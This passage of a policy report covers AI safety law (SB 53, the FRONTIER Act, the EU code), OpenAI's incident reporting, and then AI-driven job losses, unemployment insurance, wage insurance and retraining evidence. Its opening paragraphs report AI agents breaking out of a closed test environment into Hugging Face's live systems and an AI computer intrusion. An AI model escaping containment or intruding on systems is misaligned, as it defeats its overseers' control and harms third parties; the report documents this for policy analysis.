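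Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. A government taskforce is also examining whether OpenAI broke existing laws against computer intrusion. Those laws apply regardless of the model's size or the number of injuries, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is difficult when a program carried out the break-in and its operator did not expect it.

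The July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, raises the same problem. OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face's live systems. That looks more like a loss of control than the Medicare case does, and would probably count under the FRONTIER Act, though probably not under the state laws.

### What developers do differently

SB 53 has made safety plans legally binding, but it is less clear whether it has improved them. Leading developers already had frameworks before the law took effect, so publishing one in 2026 is weak evidence that it worked. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' plans against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not said how much risk they would accept or at what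 point they would pause development. Because the study was done just before California made the plans binding, scoring the 2026 versions against the same criteria would be the simplest test of whether they have improved.

Studies of documents can't show whether a company follows its plan. A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model released in February 2026, shows how hard this is for outsiders to judge. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes, and that releasing it without them broke SB 53. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

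Before 2026 this would have been a dispute over a broken promise, but SB 53 made it a possible legal violation. California's attorney general appears to have brought no public case over it or under any other part of the act. If ambiguity turns out to be a good defence, developers will have a reason to keep their plans vague.

Evidence on the EU's code is even weaker. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Because the main safety documents go only to the AI Office, outsiders mostly can't check whether signatories comply. The Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months and does not appear to have used it. Regulators may also have obtained changes that were never made public.

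Public pressure has produced some changes that no law required. On 16 September 2026, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, along with six incident reports, which did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware explains that incidents affecting third parties go on a "Slow Track", which delays publication for security reasons. A company can revise such a framework at any time and decides which incidents to delay.

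### Costs, delay and the charge of paperwork

There are no good estimates of compliance costs yet, because the audits have not started and developers don't report what they spend. As a rough illustration, if staff, reports and audits cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be 3% of AI spending for a company that only just counts as large under the FRONTIER Act (about $333 million a year) and 0.3% for one at the threshold for very large developers (about $3.3 billion a year). The bill puts its most expensive duties on very large developers.

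Monitoring models probably costs more than documenting them. In October 2026 OpenAI said it was spending over $500,000 a day to search past records for misbehaving agents, using about 7,000 processors. At that rate, a full year would cost more than $180 million, or about 0.9% of revenue if revenue were $20 billion. No American safety law required the search, so the spending isn't a compliance cost, but it is a guide to what a serious duty to look for incidents might cost.

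The state laws impose no waiting period before a release, so they could delay one only through extra testing or caution, and there is little sign that they have. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 by November, both while SB 53 was in force, and benchmark scores rose faster than before. This doesn't prove that stricter rules would be harmless, because SB 53 requires little that the leading companies weren't already doing. The clearest delay of the year, the 18 days when Fable 5 was unavailable, came from an export control.

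Industry critics expect more trouble from federal rules. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one objection to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. Sharing data does carry a risk, since every verifier with access to a developer's systems gives thieves another target. Supporters reply that the bill spares start-ups and covers only a "handful of companies", as Representative Scott Franklin says in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. That answers the complaint about small firms but not the security concern, which depends on how well the Commerce Department vets the verifiers.

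Other critics say the rules produce paperwork without making anyone safer. They are right that a developer can satisfy California's law by publishing a weak plan and following it. Supporters can point to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, in which outsiders used a published plan to challenge a release within days. Published plans are useful when someone has a reason to read them and the power to act on what they find. California's law gives the public a reason to read them but leaves enforcement to the attorney general, and the largest possible fine equals half an hour of OpenAI's revenue.

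## Detecting job losses from AI and deciding who qualifies for help

A government that wants to help workers displaced by AI must first identify them. American data up to mid-2026 show no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI, but they do show young people falling behind in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Proving that a particular person lost a job because of AI is harder still. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which required similar proof for imports, failed to reach most of the workers Congress meant it to help.

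### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a large payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do, then compared the groups' employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

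Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure compares these two changes:

gap = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

The gap was 15% in July 2025, with no comparable gap among older workers. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not fire more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks rather than to help them work.

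Critics have other explanations. Google economists blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Others point to remote work, which may make firms less willing to hire beginners who need close supervision. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations, using data from firms with records going back to 2018. The table shows how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed.

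| Factors the estimate allows for | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education explains about half. The estimate that allows for education is too imprecise to rule out AI having no effect. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect.

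The timing is also ambiguous. In *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) pointed out to a Senate subcommittee that job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. AI has probably contributed to it, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data.

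### Studies that find little effect

Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, reviewed studies that find little or no job loss. In a nationally representative survey of businesses, more than 95% of firms using AI reported no change in total employment. About 44% used it to assist workers, 10% to replace tasks and 11% to create new ones. Humlum and Vestergaard linked workers' records to their employers' use of AI in Denmark and found little effect on earnings or hours.

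These results are compatible with the ADP study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so even a sharp fall in their hiring hardly changes the total.

Payroll records leave out people who work for themselves. Palagashvili found that solo self-employment rose by 20% in the ten occupations most exposed to AI between 2022–2023 and 2025, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. Some of the young people missing from payrolls may be freelancing, whether by choice or because no one hired them.

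### Why one layoff is hard to attribute

Suppose an insurer with 100 claims handlers loses 10% of its customers, while AI lets each handler process 25% more claims. It now needs 90 ÷ 1.25 = 72 handlers, so it cuts 28 jobs. Without AI it would have needed 90 handlers, which attributes 18 of the cuts to AI. But if it had adopted AI and kept all its customers, it would have needed 80, which attributes 20 to AI. Both calculations are sound, but neither shows which handlers lost their jobs because of AI.

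If 15 handlers leave voluntarily and the insurer doesn't replace them, it has to lay off only 13. The people who would have filled the other 15 jobs never find out that they would have been hired.

Employers know more than outsiders about why they cut jobs, but the reasons they give are unreliable. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts announced job cuts and records the reasons given. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total. The monthly share rose from 7% in January to nearly 40% in May, according to Outlook Business' *AI Overtakes All Other Reasons For US Job Cuts* (2026). After three quiet months, it was 28% in November, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Nos EUA, cortes de vagas saltam 71%*. A few large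 announcements can move these figures. So can a fashion for blaming AI, which sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales or too much hiring. The researcher Fabian Stephany suspects that firms use AI to make "good excuses".

Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose AI's role in their WARN notices, the advance warnings they must give before mass layoffs. Giella reports that no notice cited AI in the first year. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts. Employers also gain nothing by ticking the box, and may worry about how regulators or unions will use the answer.

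### What happened when aid depended on cause

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. In its later form, a group of workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Labor Department. An investigator checked whether imports or a move of production abroad had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. If the department certified the group, each worker still had to apply to the state for benefits.

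Workers' chances of getting help depended partly on how strictly the law defined the cause of a job loss, and partly on which administration and investigator handled the case. The 1962 law required imports resulting from trade agreements to be the major cause, and officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in more than six years, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026). Congress loosened the test in 1974. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% in 1981 and 1982 after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach. In later decades, some investigators were much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry.

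The programme was also small and slow. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but TAA covered an average of only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Some workers waited months or years for help, although recent studies suggest that those who got it benefited. Service workers could not qualify until 2009. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and since then it has helped only workers who were approved earlier.

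Investigators would find AI harder to trace than imports, because customs officers record what enters the country but nobody keeps a comparable record of AI use. Palagashvili notes that the share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17% in November 2025 just because the Census Bureau broadened its question. A test modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) would also exclude young people who were never hired, the group for which the evidence of harm is strongest.

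### Rules that do not require proof of cause

A government can avoid the question by helping everyone who loses a job, or by using a signal that is easier to observe. The table applies five rules to three people: one of the insurer's claims handlers, a graduate the insurer would have hired, and a warehouse worker whose employer lost its main customer.

| Eligibility rule | Claims handler | Graduate | Warehouse worker |
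|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that AI caused the loss | If the petition succeeds | No | No |
| Any lost job | Yes | No | Yes |
| Longer benefits when unemployment is high | Only in a downturn | Only if the rules cover people without a work history | Only in a downturn |
| Listed occupation | If listed | Only if the rules cover new entrants | If listed |
| WARN notice | If the layoff is large enough | No | If the layoff is large enough |

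The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October 2026, would tie the length of unemployment benefits to the unemployment rate. Benefits could last 52 weeks once the rate reached 8.5%, compared with the present standard of up to 26 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Such a trigger is quick and hard to manipulate, but it can miss losses concentrated in a few occupations. The national rate was about 4.2% in autumn 2026. With a labour force of about 170 million, it would reach 8.5% only if some 7 million more people were out of work. Whatever the unemployment rate, the bill would also set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* adds that the bill would retrain workers displaced by AI, so officials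 would still have to decide which workers AI had displaced.

Equitable Growth suggests presuming that workers in certain high-risk occupations qualify for help when they lose their jobs. This would be much faster than a petition, but the list would contain mistakes. In the ADP data, employment of young workers rose in about 30% of the occupations most exposed to AI and failed to rise in about 40% of the least exposed. Predictions can be even less reliable. A decade ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists, but demand for them has since grown.

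Regional aid suits a town that loses its main factory better than it suits AI job losses, if those are spread across offices throughout the country. The precedent is also poor, since a community programme set up after the 1993 trade deal with Mexico and Canada received less than $45 million and took over three years to start paying out.

Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, proposes automatically enrolling workers who receive a WARN notice. That would need almost no new paperwork, but it would leave out most people who lose their jobs in small layoffs.

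### What the two reporting bills would show

Two Senate bills would collect better data. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would make listed companies and federal agencies report four numbers every quarter:

- people laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- people hired because of AI
- vacated positions left unfilled because of AI
- people in retraining because of AI

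The Labor Department would publish the results within 60 days of the end of each quarter and decide which private companies also had to report. Counting unfilled positions improves on layoff notices because it would include the insurer's 15 vacancies, but it would miss positions that a growing company never created. Each number also covers only changes "substantially due" to AI. The bill does not define that phrase and sets no penalty for a wrong answer, so the insurer could defend a wide range of figures.

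The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* relies more on statistical agencies. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, invite companies to share data voluntarily, and track how workers move between at least 15 occupations. Employers would have to state in WARN notices whether AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff and estimate the percentage of job losses it caused. A good-faith estimate would be enough, and the Labor Department would issue guidance on making one. New York's employers have lacked such guidance.

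Palagashvili supports the bill but points out that it wouldn't link firms' answers about AI to records of their hiring, departures and pay. With that link, researchers could compare firms that adopt AI with similar firms that don't. The comparison still wouldn't prove that AI caused any difference in jobs or pay, because firms that adopt AI may differ in other ways. Neither bill would establish whether a particular worker lost their job because of AI, so an aid programme couldn't rely on either bill alone to decide who qualifies.

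As of 3 December 2026 Congress had passed neither bill, but states are moving faster. California's SB 951, signed in September, will require employers to disclose AI's role in mass layoffs from July 2027, and Connecticut began asking about it in WARN notices in October. New York's legislature passed a bill in June that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report yearly, with penalties of up to $500 a day if they don't. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in late July, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

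### AI-specific or general aid

Dunn argues for "AI Adjustment Assistance" modelled on TAA, with longer unemployment benefits, wage supplements and health coverage. Workers displaced by AI may need more than a few months of benefits, because their occupation may be shrinking and their experience may be worth less to other employers. A targeted programme can also afford to give each person more. AI accounted for about a fifth of the cuts that Challenger counted, so offering the same package to everyone in those announcements would cost roughly five times as much as limiting it to workers displaced by AI. The difference would be larger in practice, since most layoffs in the United States never appear in such announcements.

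The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* instead favors unemployment insurance, because nobody knows which workers AI will displace and every state already has this system, which pays out whatever caused the job loss. The article concedes that the system needs repair, as its failures during the pandemic showed. Equitable Growth adds that it would be perverse to give a well-paid programmer displaced by AI much more help than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason.

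The general approach has better evidence. TAA's long record shows that requiring workers to prove why they lost their jobs can exclude the people the programme is meant to help, and AI would make the cause harder to prove. Some workers do face a longer, harder search, which is the best argument for special treatment, but a programme can test for that directly, for example by giving extra help to anyone who is still unemployed after six months or has to change occupation. A former claims handler could then qualify without proving why the insurer let them go. The graduate would still get nothing from either kind of programme unless the rules also covered first-time jobseekers.

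## Income support, wage insurance and retraining

Losing a stable job usually costs a worker much more than the pay they miss while unemployed. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan showed this in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) with records from Pennsylvania. They followed people who had worked for one employer for at least six years and left while it was cutting 30% or more of its staff, and compared them with similar people who kept their jobs. The displaced workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left. Six years after leaving, they still earned about 25% less than expected.

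For a claims handler on $60,000, a 25% loss is $15,000 a year. Davis and von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), added up such losses over 20 years for men with at least three years in the job, giving less weight to later years. The total came to 1.4 years of previous earnings if the layoff happened when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. That would be $84,000 or $168,000 for the claims handler.

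Displaced workers lose earnings partly because some of their skills are useful only to their old employer, or because that employer paid unusually well. *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (Huckfeldt, 2022) found that the losses fall mostly on people who move into lower-paid occupations. This is a bad sign for workers displaced by AI, which may shrink a whole occupation rather than one firm. However, Pennsylvania's steel industry was collapsing in the early 1980s, so the 25% estimate from there may be too high for office workers in a healthier job market.

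### Unemployment insurance

Payroll taxes on employers fund most American unemployment benefits. To qualify, a worker must have earned enough over roughly the past year, have lost their job through no fault of their own, and be looking for another. States usually pay about half of the previous weekly wage up to a maximum, which replaces only a small share of a professional's pay.

The table shows the weekly payment in two states and under a 2025 bill by Senator Ron Wyden. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises legislation, the bill would have set benefits at at least 75% of previous pay, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. The last column uses an assumed average weekly wage of $1,350.

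| Previous salary | Florida | California | Minimum under Wyden's 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $275 (24% of pay) | $450 (39%) | $865 (75%) |
| $120,000 | $275 (12%) | $450 (20%) | $900 (39%) |
| Standard maximum duration | 12 weeks | 26 weeks | At least 26 weeks |

The claims handler could collect at most $3,300 in total in Florida and $11,700 in California. Both amounts are less than one year of the long-term loss that Jacobson and colleagues would predict.

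Many unemployed people receive no unemployment insurance. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people didn't apply, partly because the rules are confusing and the forms complicated. Freelancers usually can't qualify because no employer pays unemployment insurance tax for them, and new graduates rarely have enough past earnings. Labour experts interviewed for Casselman's *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (2026) doubted that the system would cover many of the workers most at risk from AI.

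In spring 2020, the pandemic raised new unemployment claims from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, nearly ten times the previous record, which overwhelmed state systems, according to *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t* (2026), a paper from the workers' rights group NELP. AI would probably displace people more gradually than the pandemic did, which would give states more time to process claims but keep the claims coming for longer.

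More generous benefits do lead people to take longer to find work, which is the usual objection to them, but the effect is small. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2012) studied German rules that lengthen benefits at certain ages, and found that each extra month of entitlement added about a tenth of a month to people's time out of work. If the same held in the United States, extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would add two to three weeks to the average search. Equitable Growth also cites a study of California records from 2000 to 2020 that found little reduction in people's willingness to work.

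There is less agreement on whether longer benefits help people find better jobs. Equitable Growth reports that workers in North Carolina ended up in less suitable and lower-paid jobs after the state cut benefits in 2013. But in Germany, Schmieder and colleagues found slightly lower wages among people entitled to longer benefits, because employers offered less to those who had been out of work for longer. The stronger case for unemployment insurance is that it lets a household pay its bills, though it does little about the years of lower pay that follow a job loss.

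### Senator Wyden's bill

Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which he released in draft on 23 October 2026, would add three things to the longer benefits and national minimum standards described earlier:

- a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular system, including gig workers
- "Transition Wages" for workers displaced by AI while they study or retrain
- a trial of tuition assistance for people in job training

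The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says the bill expands Wyden's earlier one, but gives no benefit formula. If the bill keeps the old formula, lower-paid workers would gain most, as the table shows, but a displaced programmer earning $120,000 would still lose more than 60% of their pay.

The allowance could matter more than the formula because it might reach graduates whom firms never hire. A 2023 version offered $250 a week and explicitly included people entering the labour market, according to KTVZ's *Wyden, colleagues introduce bill to overhaul unemployment insurance* (2023). At that rate, a graduate who searched for six months would receive $6,500.

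It is less clear how long Transition Wages would last. Blake gives a maximum of 26 additional weeks, but also cites a Roll Call report of income support for up to two years. The longer figure may include other benefits. The difference matters to anyone choosing a course, because 26 weeks is enough for a certificate but a nursing qualification takes about two years.

As of early December 2026, the bill was still a draft. The current Congress ends on 3 January, so Wyden would have to start again in the next one, when he is due to chair the Finance Committee, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

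### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when a worker takes a job, however badly it pays. Wage insurance starts at that point. From 2009, TAA offered a version to displaced workers aged 50 or over, who could take it instead of the programme's compulsory training. The formula was:

yearly payment = 50% × (old yearly wage − new yearly wage)

A 55-year-old whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would get half of the $16,000 difference, or $8,000 a year, bringing their income to $52,000. Payments could last two years, but the law capped the total at $10,000, so this worker's payments would run out after 15 months. The new job also had to pay no more than $50,000 a year, so someone whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would have received nothing.

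The best evidence on the programme comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). They linked TAA petitions to Census records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with those who lost them just after. The two groups should be almost identical apart from their access to wage insurance.

Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To remove this effect, Hyman and colleagues measured the same age gap among workers whose TAA petitions the government had refused, who couldn't get wage insurance at any age. They subtracted this from the gap among approved workers.

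Compared with workers just too young to qualify, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed over the first two years. The effect faded to zero after four years. By then, eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the insurance payments, a gain of about 26% over the younger group's average of $68,630. They earned more mainly because they went back to work about three months sooner.

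The size of the effect depends heavily on the subtraction. A chart in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, NBER's summary of the study, shows the refused group's line falling to about −$14,000 after four years. If that line shows the gap between older and younger refused workers, the direct comparison among approved workers gives a gain of only about $4,000, and the subtraction adds the rest. Hyman and colleagues defend the subtraction with several checks. For example, the approved and refused groups show similar effects at age 55, when only the disability rules change. The direct comparison also points in the same direction, so wage insurance probably helps, but the exact figure is less certain.

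Hyman and colleagues found no evidence that wage insurance led to lower wages in people's new jobs, although critics had expected it to push people into bad jobs. They also found no sign that it helped people move into growing industries, which its supporters had hoped it would do.

The programme appears to have paid for itself, as Hyman and colleagues calculate that lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue across everyone eligible exceeded the cost of the payments. If the 55-year-old goes back to work three months earlier and earns an extra $11,000, the government saves 13 weeks of benefits at $400 a week. If it also collects a quarter of the extra earnings in tax, it gains $7,950 in total. That is less than the $10,000 this worker could receive, but other eligible workers cost less because they search harder and then find jobs that pay too much for them to qualify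 for a large payment, or any payment.

A much larger programme might be less effective. If thousands of displaced claims handlers in one city search harder for the same vacancies, some will only get jobs that others would have taken. The study covers people around 50. A 30-year-old with a subsidy might settle for a low-paid job when training would have been worth more over the rest of their career.

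Eligibility rules also affect how well wage insurance works. Canada tested a 75% subsidy in the 1990s, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the effects were modest. Among American workers who were eligible for wage insurance and found a job, more than 40% took longer than that. Germany required people to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

The findings are fairly encouraging for workers displaced by AI. TAA covered some service workers as well as factory workers, and the effects did not differ by education or local unemployment. But the programme's pay limits would exclude many professionals. If the limits were raised to include them, the largest payments would go to people who had been well paid. Congress could limit this by lowering the percentage of lost wages replaced for higher earners.

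### What retraining has achieved

Evaluations of retraining differ widely in their results, even for the same programme. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used the differences between lenient and strict TAA investigators described earlier. Petitions were assigned to investigators more or less by chance, so workers approved only because their investigator was lenient should resemble those who were refused. Using records for about 300,000 workers, Hyman found that approval raised earnings by a total of about $50,000 over ten years, after an initial loss of about $10,000 during training.

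That is a large gain, but the yearly benefit had disappeared by the end of the decade. The gain is also only a third of what a worker would lose over the same period from a 25% cut to a $60,000 salary.

Mathematica, a research company, reached the opposite conclusion in a 2012 evaluation of TAA for the Labor Department. It matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits and found that the participants were earning less four years later. The matching could not account for every difference between the two groups. People who expect to find a job soon have less reason to enrol in a long course, so participants may have had worse job prospects from the start. Hyman's design handles this problem better. Mathematica's follow-up also ended before most of the gains would have appeared, because many participants spent two of the four years in training.

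Mathematica's later evaluation of the main federal job training programmes randomly assigned jobseekers in 28 areas to three groups, so that differences in who chose to enrol would not bias the results. The first group could use only basic services such as job listings. The second also got individual help from staff, such as career advice and skills assessments. The third could get all of this and public money for a course.

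Over 30 months, help from staff raised earnings by 7% to 20%, depending on the comparison. Also offering money for a course produced no measurable further gain. Many people in the other groups found courses and paid for them in other ways, so the result shows that adding this particular funding did little, at least over that period, but is limited evidence against training itself. It also suggests that governments should pay for good advisers before more courses.

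Programmes that train people for a specific industry, with employers' help, have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found earnings gains of 12% to 34% after training. The programmes screened applicants for motivation and basic skills, trained them for a certificate that local employers recognised, and helped with problems such as transport and childcare. Earnings rose mostly because people moved into better-paid industries, such as IT and health care, and not just because more of them had jobs.

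One of these programmes, Year Up, gives young adults about six months of classes and then a six-month internship at a company, often in IT or financial services. It raised participants' earnings by roughly $7,000 a year. It cost about $28,000 per participant, and employers paid more than half of that through fees for their interns.

### Why the results differ, and whether they apply to office workers

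The successful programmes differ from an ordinary training voucher mainly in whom they admit and what they teach. WorkAdvance, another of the four programmes, admitted only about one in five applicants. Screening doesn't invalidate the trials, since both the trained and untrained groups had passed it, but the same course might do less for the applicants who were rejected. An employer-backed programme can also drop a course when firms stop hiring for that job, while someone with a voucher may choose a subject just because the college teaches it.

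Displaced office workers have an advantage over the people in these trials, since most already have the basic skills that the programmes screen for, but they also have less to gain. A shop worker on $22,000 who becomes an IT support technician on $38,000 gains $16,000 a year. A claims handler who used to earn $60,000 and makes the same move ends up $22,000 below their old salary, though they may still be far better off than they would have been without the training. Researchers who pooled over 200 evaluations of employment programmes also found smaller gains for older workers, who have fewer years left to earn back the cost of a course.

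*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) used records of 1.6 million periods of federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 to compare trainees with similar people who had received only help with their job search. Workers from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, but about 25% less than workers from the least exposed occupations. Among exposed workers, those who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. The researchers estimate that people in 25% to 40% of occupations could earn more by moving into work that uses AI more.

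These results are evidence against sending every displaced worker on an AI course, but they have two important limits. The workers were not randomly assigned to training, so the trainees may have been more determined than the comparison group. Almost all the data also predate employers' wide use of language models, so the study shows how well people from these occupations retrained when AI was not yet competing for the jobs.

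The number of people who need new jobs at once could also change the results. In France, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly varied how many unemployed young graduates in each area were offered help with their job search. Those who got help were more likely to find a stable job, but partly at the expense of other jobseekers, especially where jobs were scarce. A small trial can therefore make a programme look more useful than it would be nationwide. This problem is less likely in health care and the skilled trades, where workers are often in short supply, than in the remaining office jobs.

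### Denmark's combination

Danish employers can dismiss staff fairly easily, but workers who belong to an unemployment fund can get up to 90% of their previous pay for two years. A cap on payments makes the percentage much lower for professionals, as in the United States. In return, job centres require claimants to attend regular meetings and take part in training or work placements. Denmark spends around 2% of its national income on job placement, training and similar measures, compared with about 0.1% in the United States.

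Danish workers recover relatively well from losing their jobs. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to seven countries and found that Danes earned about 10% less five years after a job loss than similar workers who had kept their jobs. In Italy, Spain and Portugal the loss was about three times as large, mainly because fewer people found work. The comparison doesn't prove that Danish policy is responsible, because Denmark also had lower unemployment and a different mix of industries.

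Experiments within Denmark are more informative about the policies themselves. In 2005 and 2006, officials in two regions randomly chose about half of the newly unemployed for earlier and more frequent meetings, along with compulsory programmes. These people typically found work after 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for the others. Graversen and van Ours (2008) attribute most of the difference to the meetings. This fits Mathematica's finding in the United States that help from staff is worth paying for.

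Denmark also offers the clearest evidence on people who can't go back to their old occupation. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2023) studies workers who had suffered physical injuries, some of whom were eligible for a university course because of their earlier vocational training. Those who retrained earned 25% more than before they were injured, and the paper estimates that without the degree they would have been on disability benefits. The government recovered about four times the cost of their education.

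The injured workers, however, moved from physical work to office work, which is the work AI now does best. A displaced claims handler might have to go the other way, into care work or a trade. There is much less evidence on how well office workers make that move, and many of the available jobs pay less than their old ones.

### If AI takes the next job too

All of this support assumes that displaced workers can find another job and keep it for a reasonable time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described AI as a general substitute for labour. If so, AI could also take over the jobs people retrain for. *As Sanders and Trump Propose AI Wealth Funds*, a press release for a company that sells career advice, makes this argument, but the objection is still serious.

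Its force depends on how quickly the next job disappears. Suppose that a course costs $10,000, the worker gives up $15,000 of earnings to take it, and the new job pays $8,000 a year more than they could otherwise have earned. The training pays for itself after a little over three years. If the new job has a yearly probability *p* of disappearing, it lasts on average for 1 ÷ *p* years, so:

expected gain = $8,000 ÷ *p* − $25,000

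At a 10% yearly risk, the expected gain is $55,000. At 40%, the worker can expect to lose $5,000. The break-even point is 32%. (The calculation leaves out retirement and treats money in later years as equal to money now.)

No large occupation has lost jobs at close to 32% a year because of AI, and total employment has held steady, so retraining still makes sense for many workers. Long courses are riskier than the calculation suggests, because the job could disappear before the student graduates. This risk favours short courses and apprenticeships, which pay people while they train. It also favours general skills, such as managing projects or caring for patients, that people can use in more than one job.

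Wage insurance is less exposed to this risk because it requires no investment in a particular occupation. If AI pushes people into worse-paid work, wage insurance can make up part of the lost pay, but its payments end after two years and don't help anyone who can't find a job at any wage. Unemployment insurance is also temporary, and even a year of benefits only postpones the problem if the jobs don't come back.

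If demand for human labour fell across the economy, people would need income that didn't depend on finding work. One option is a regular cash payment to everyone. The largest recent American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' income, apart from the payments, fell by around $1,500 a year relative to the comparison group.

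People working less is a loss today because employers want the labour. It would matter much less if AI could do the same work, and it might even leave more jobs for others. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when most people have no prospect of a job, because its participants could still look for one and knew that the payments would end.

Another option is to give the public a share in the companies that profit from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would create a $7 trillion fund, financed by the largest AI companies, that would pay each American an estimated $1,000 a year. The Trump administration has also discussed taking public stakes in AI companies. Since 1982, Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a similar but smaller fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend had no effect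 on the share of Alaskans in work, though more worked part-time.

A fund is attractive because it insures people against losing their wages to AI. If AI replaced much of the workforce, the companies that owned it should become far more valuable, and the public's dividends would rise as wages fell. Dividends would be small if AI turned out to be less capable, but people would still have their jobs.

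The amounts now under discussion would not replace a salary. For the claims handler, $1,000 a year would replace less than 2% of the lost $60,000. To pay everyone $15,000 a year at the same rate of return, the fund would need $105 trillion, more than three times the annual output of the US economy. A fund could grow towards that size only if AI made the economy much larger, so governments would have to build up the public's share before they knew whether people would need it.

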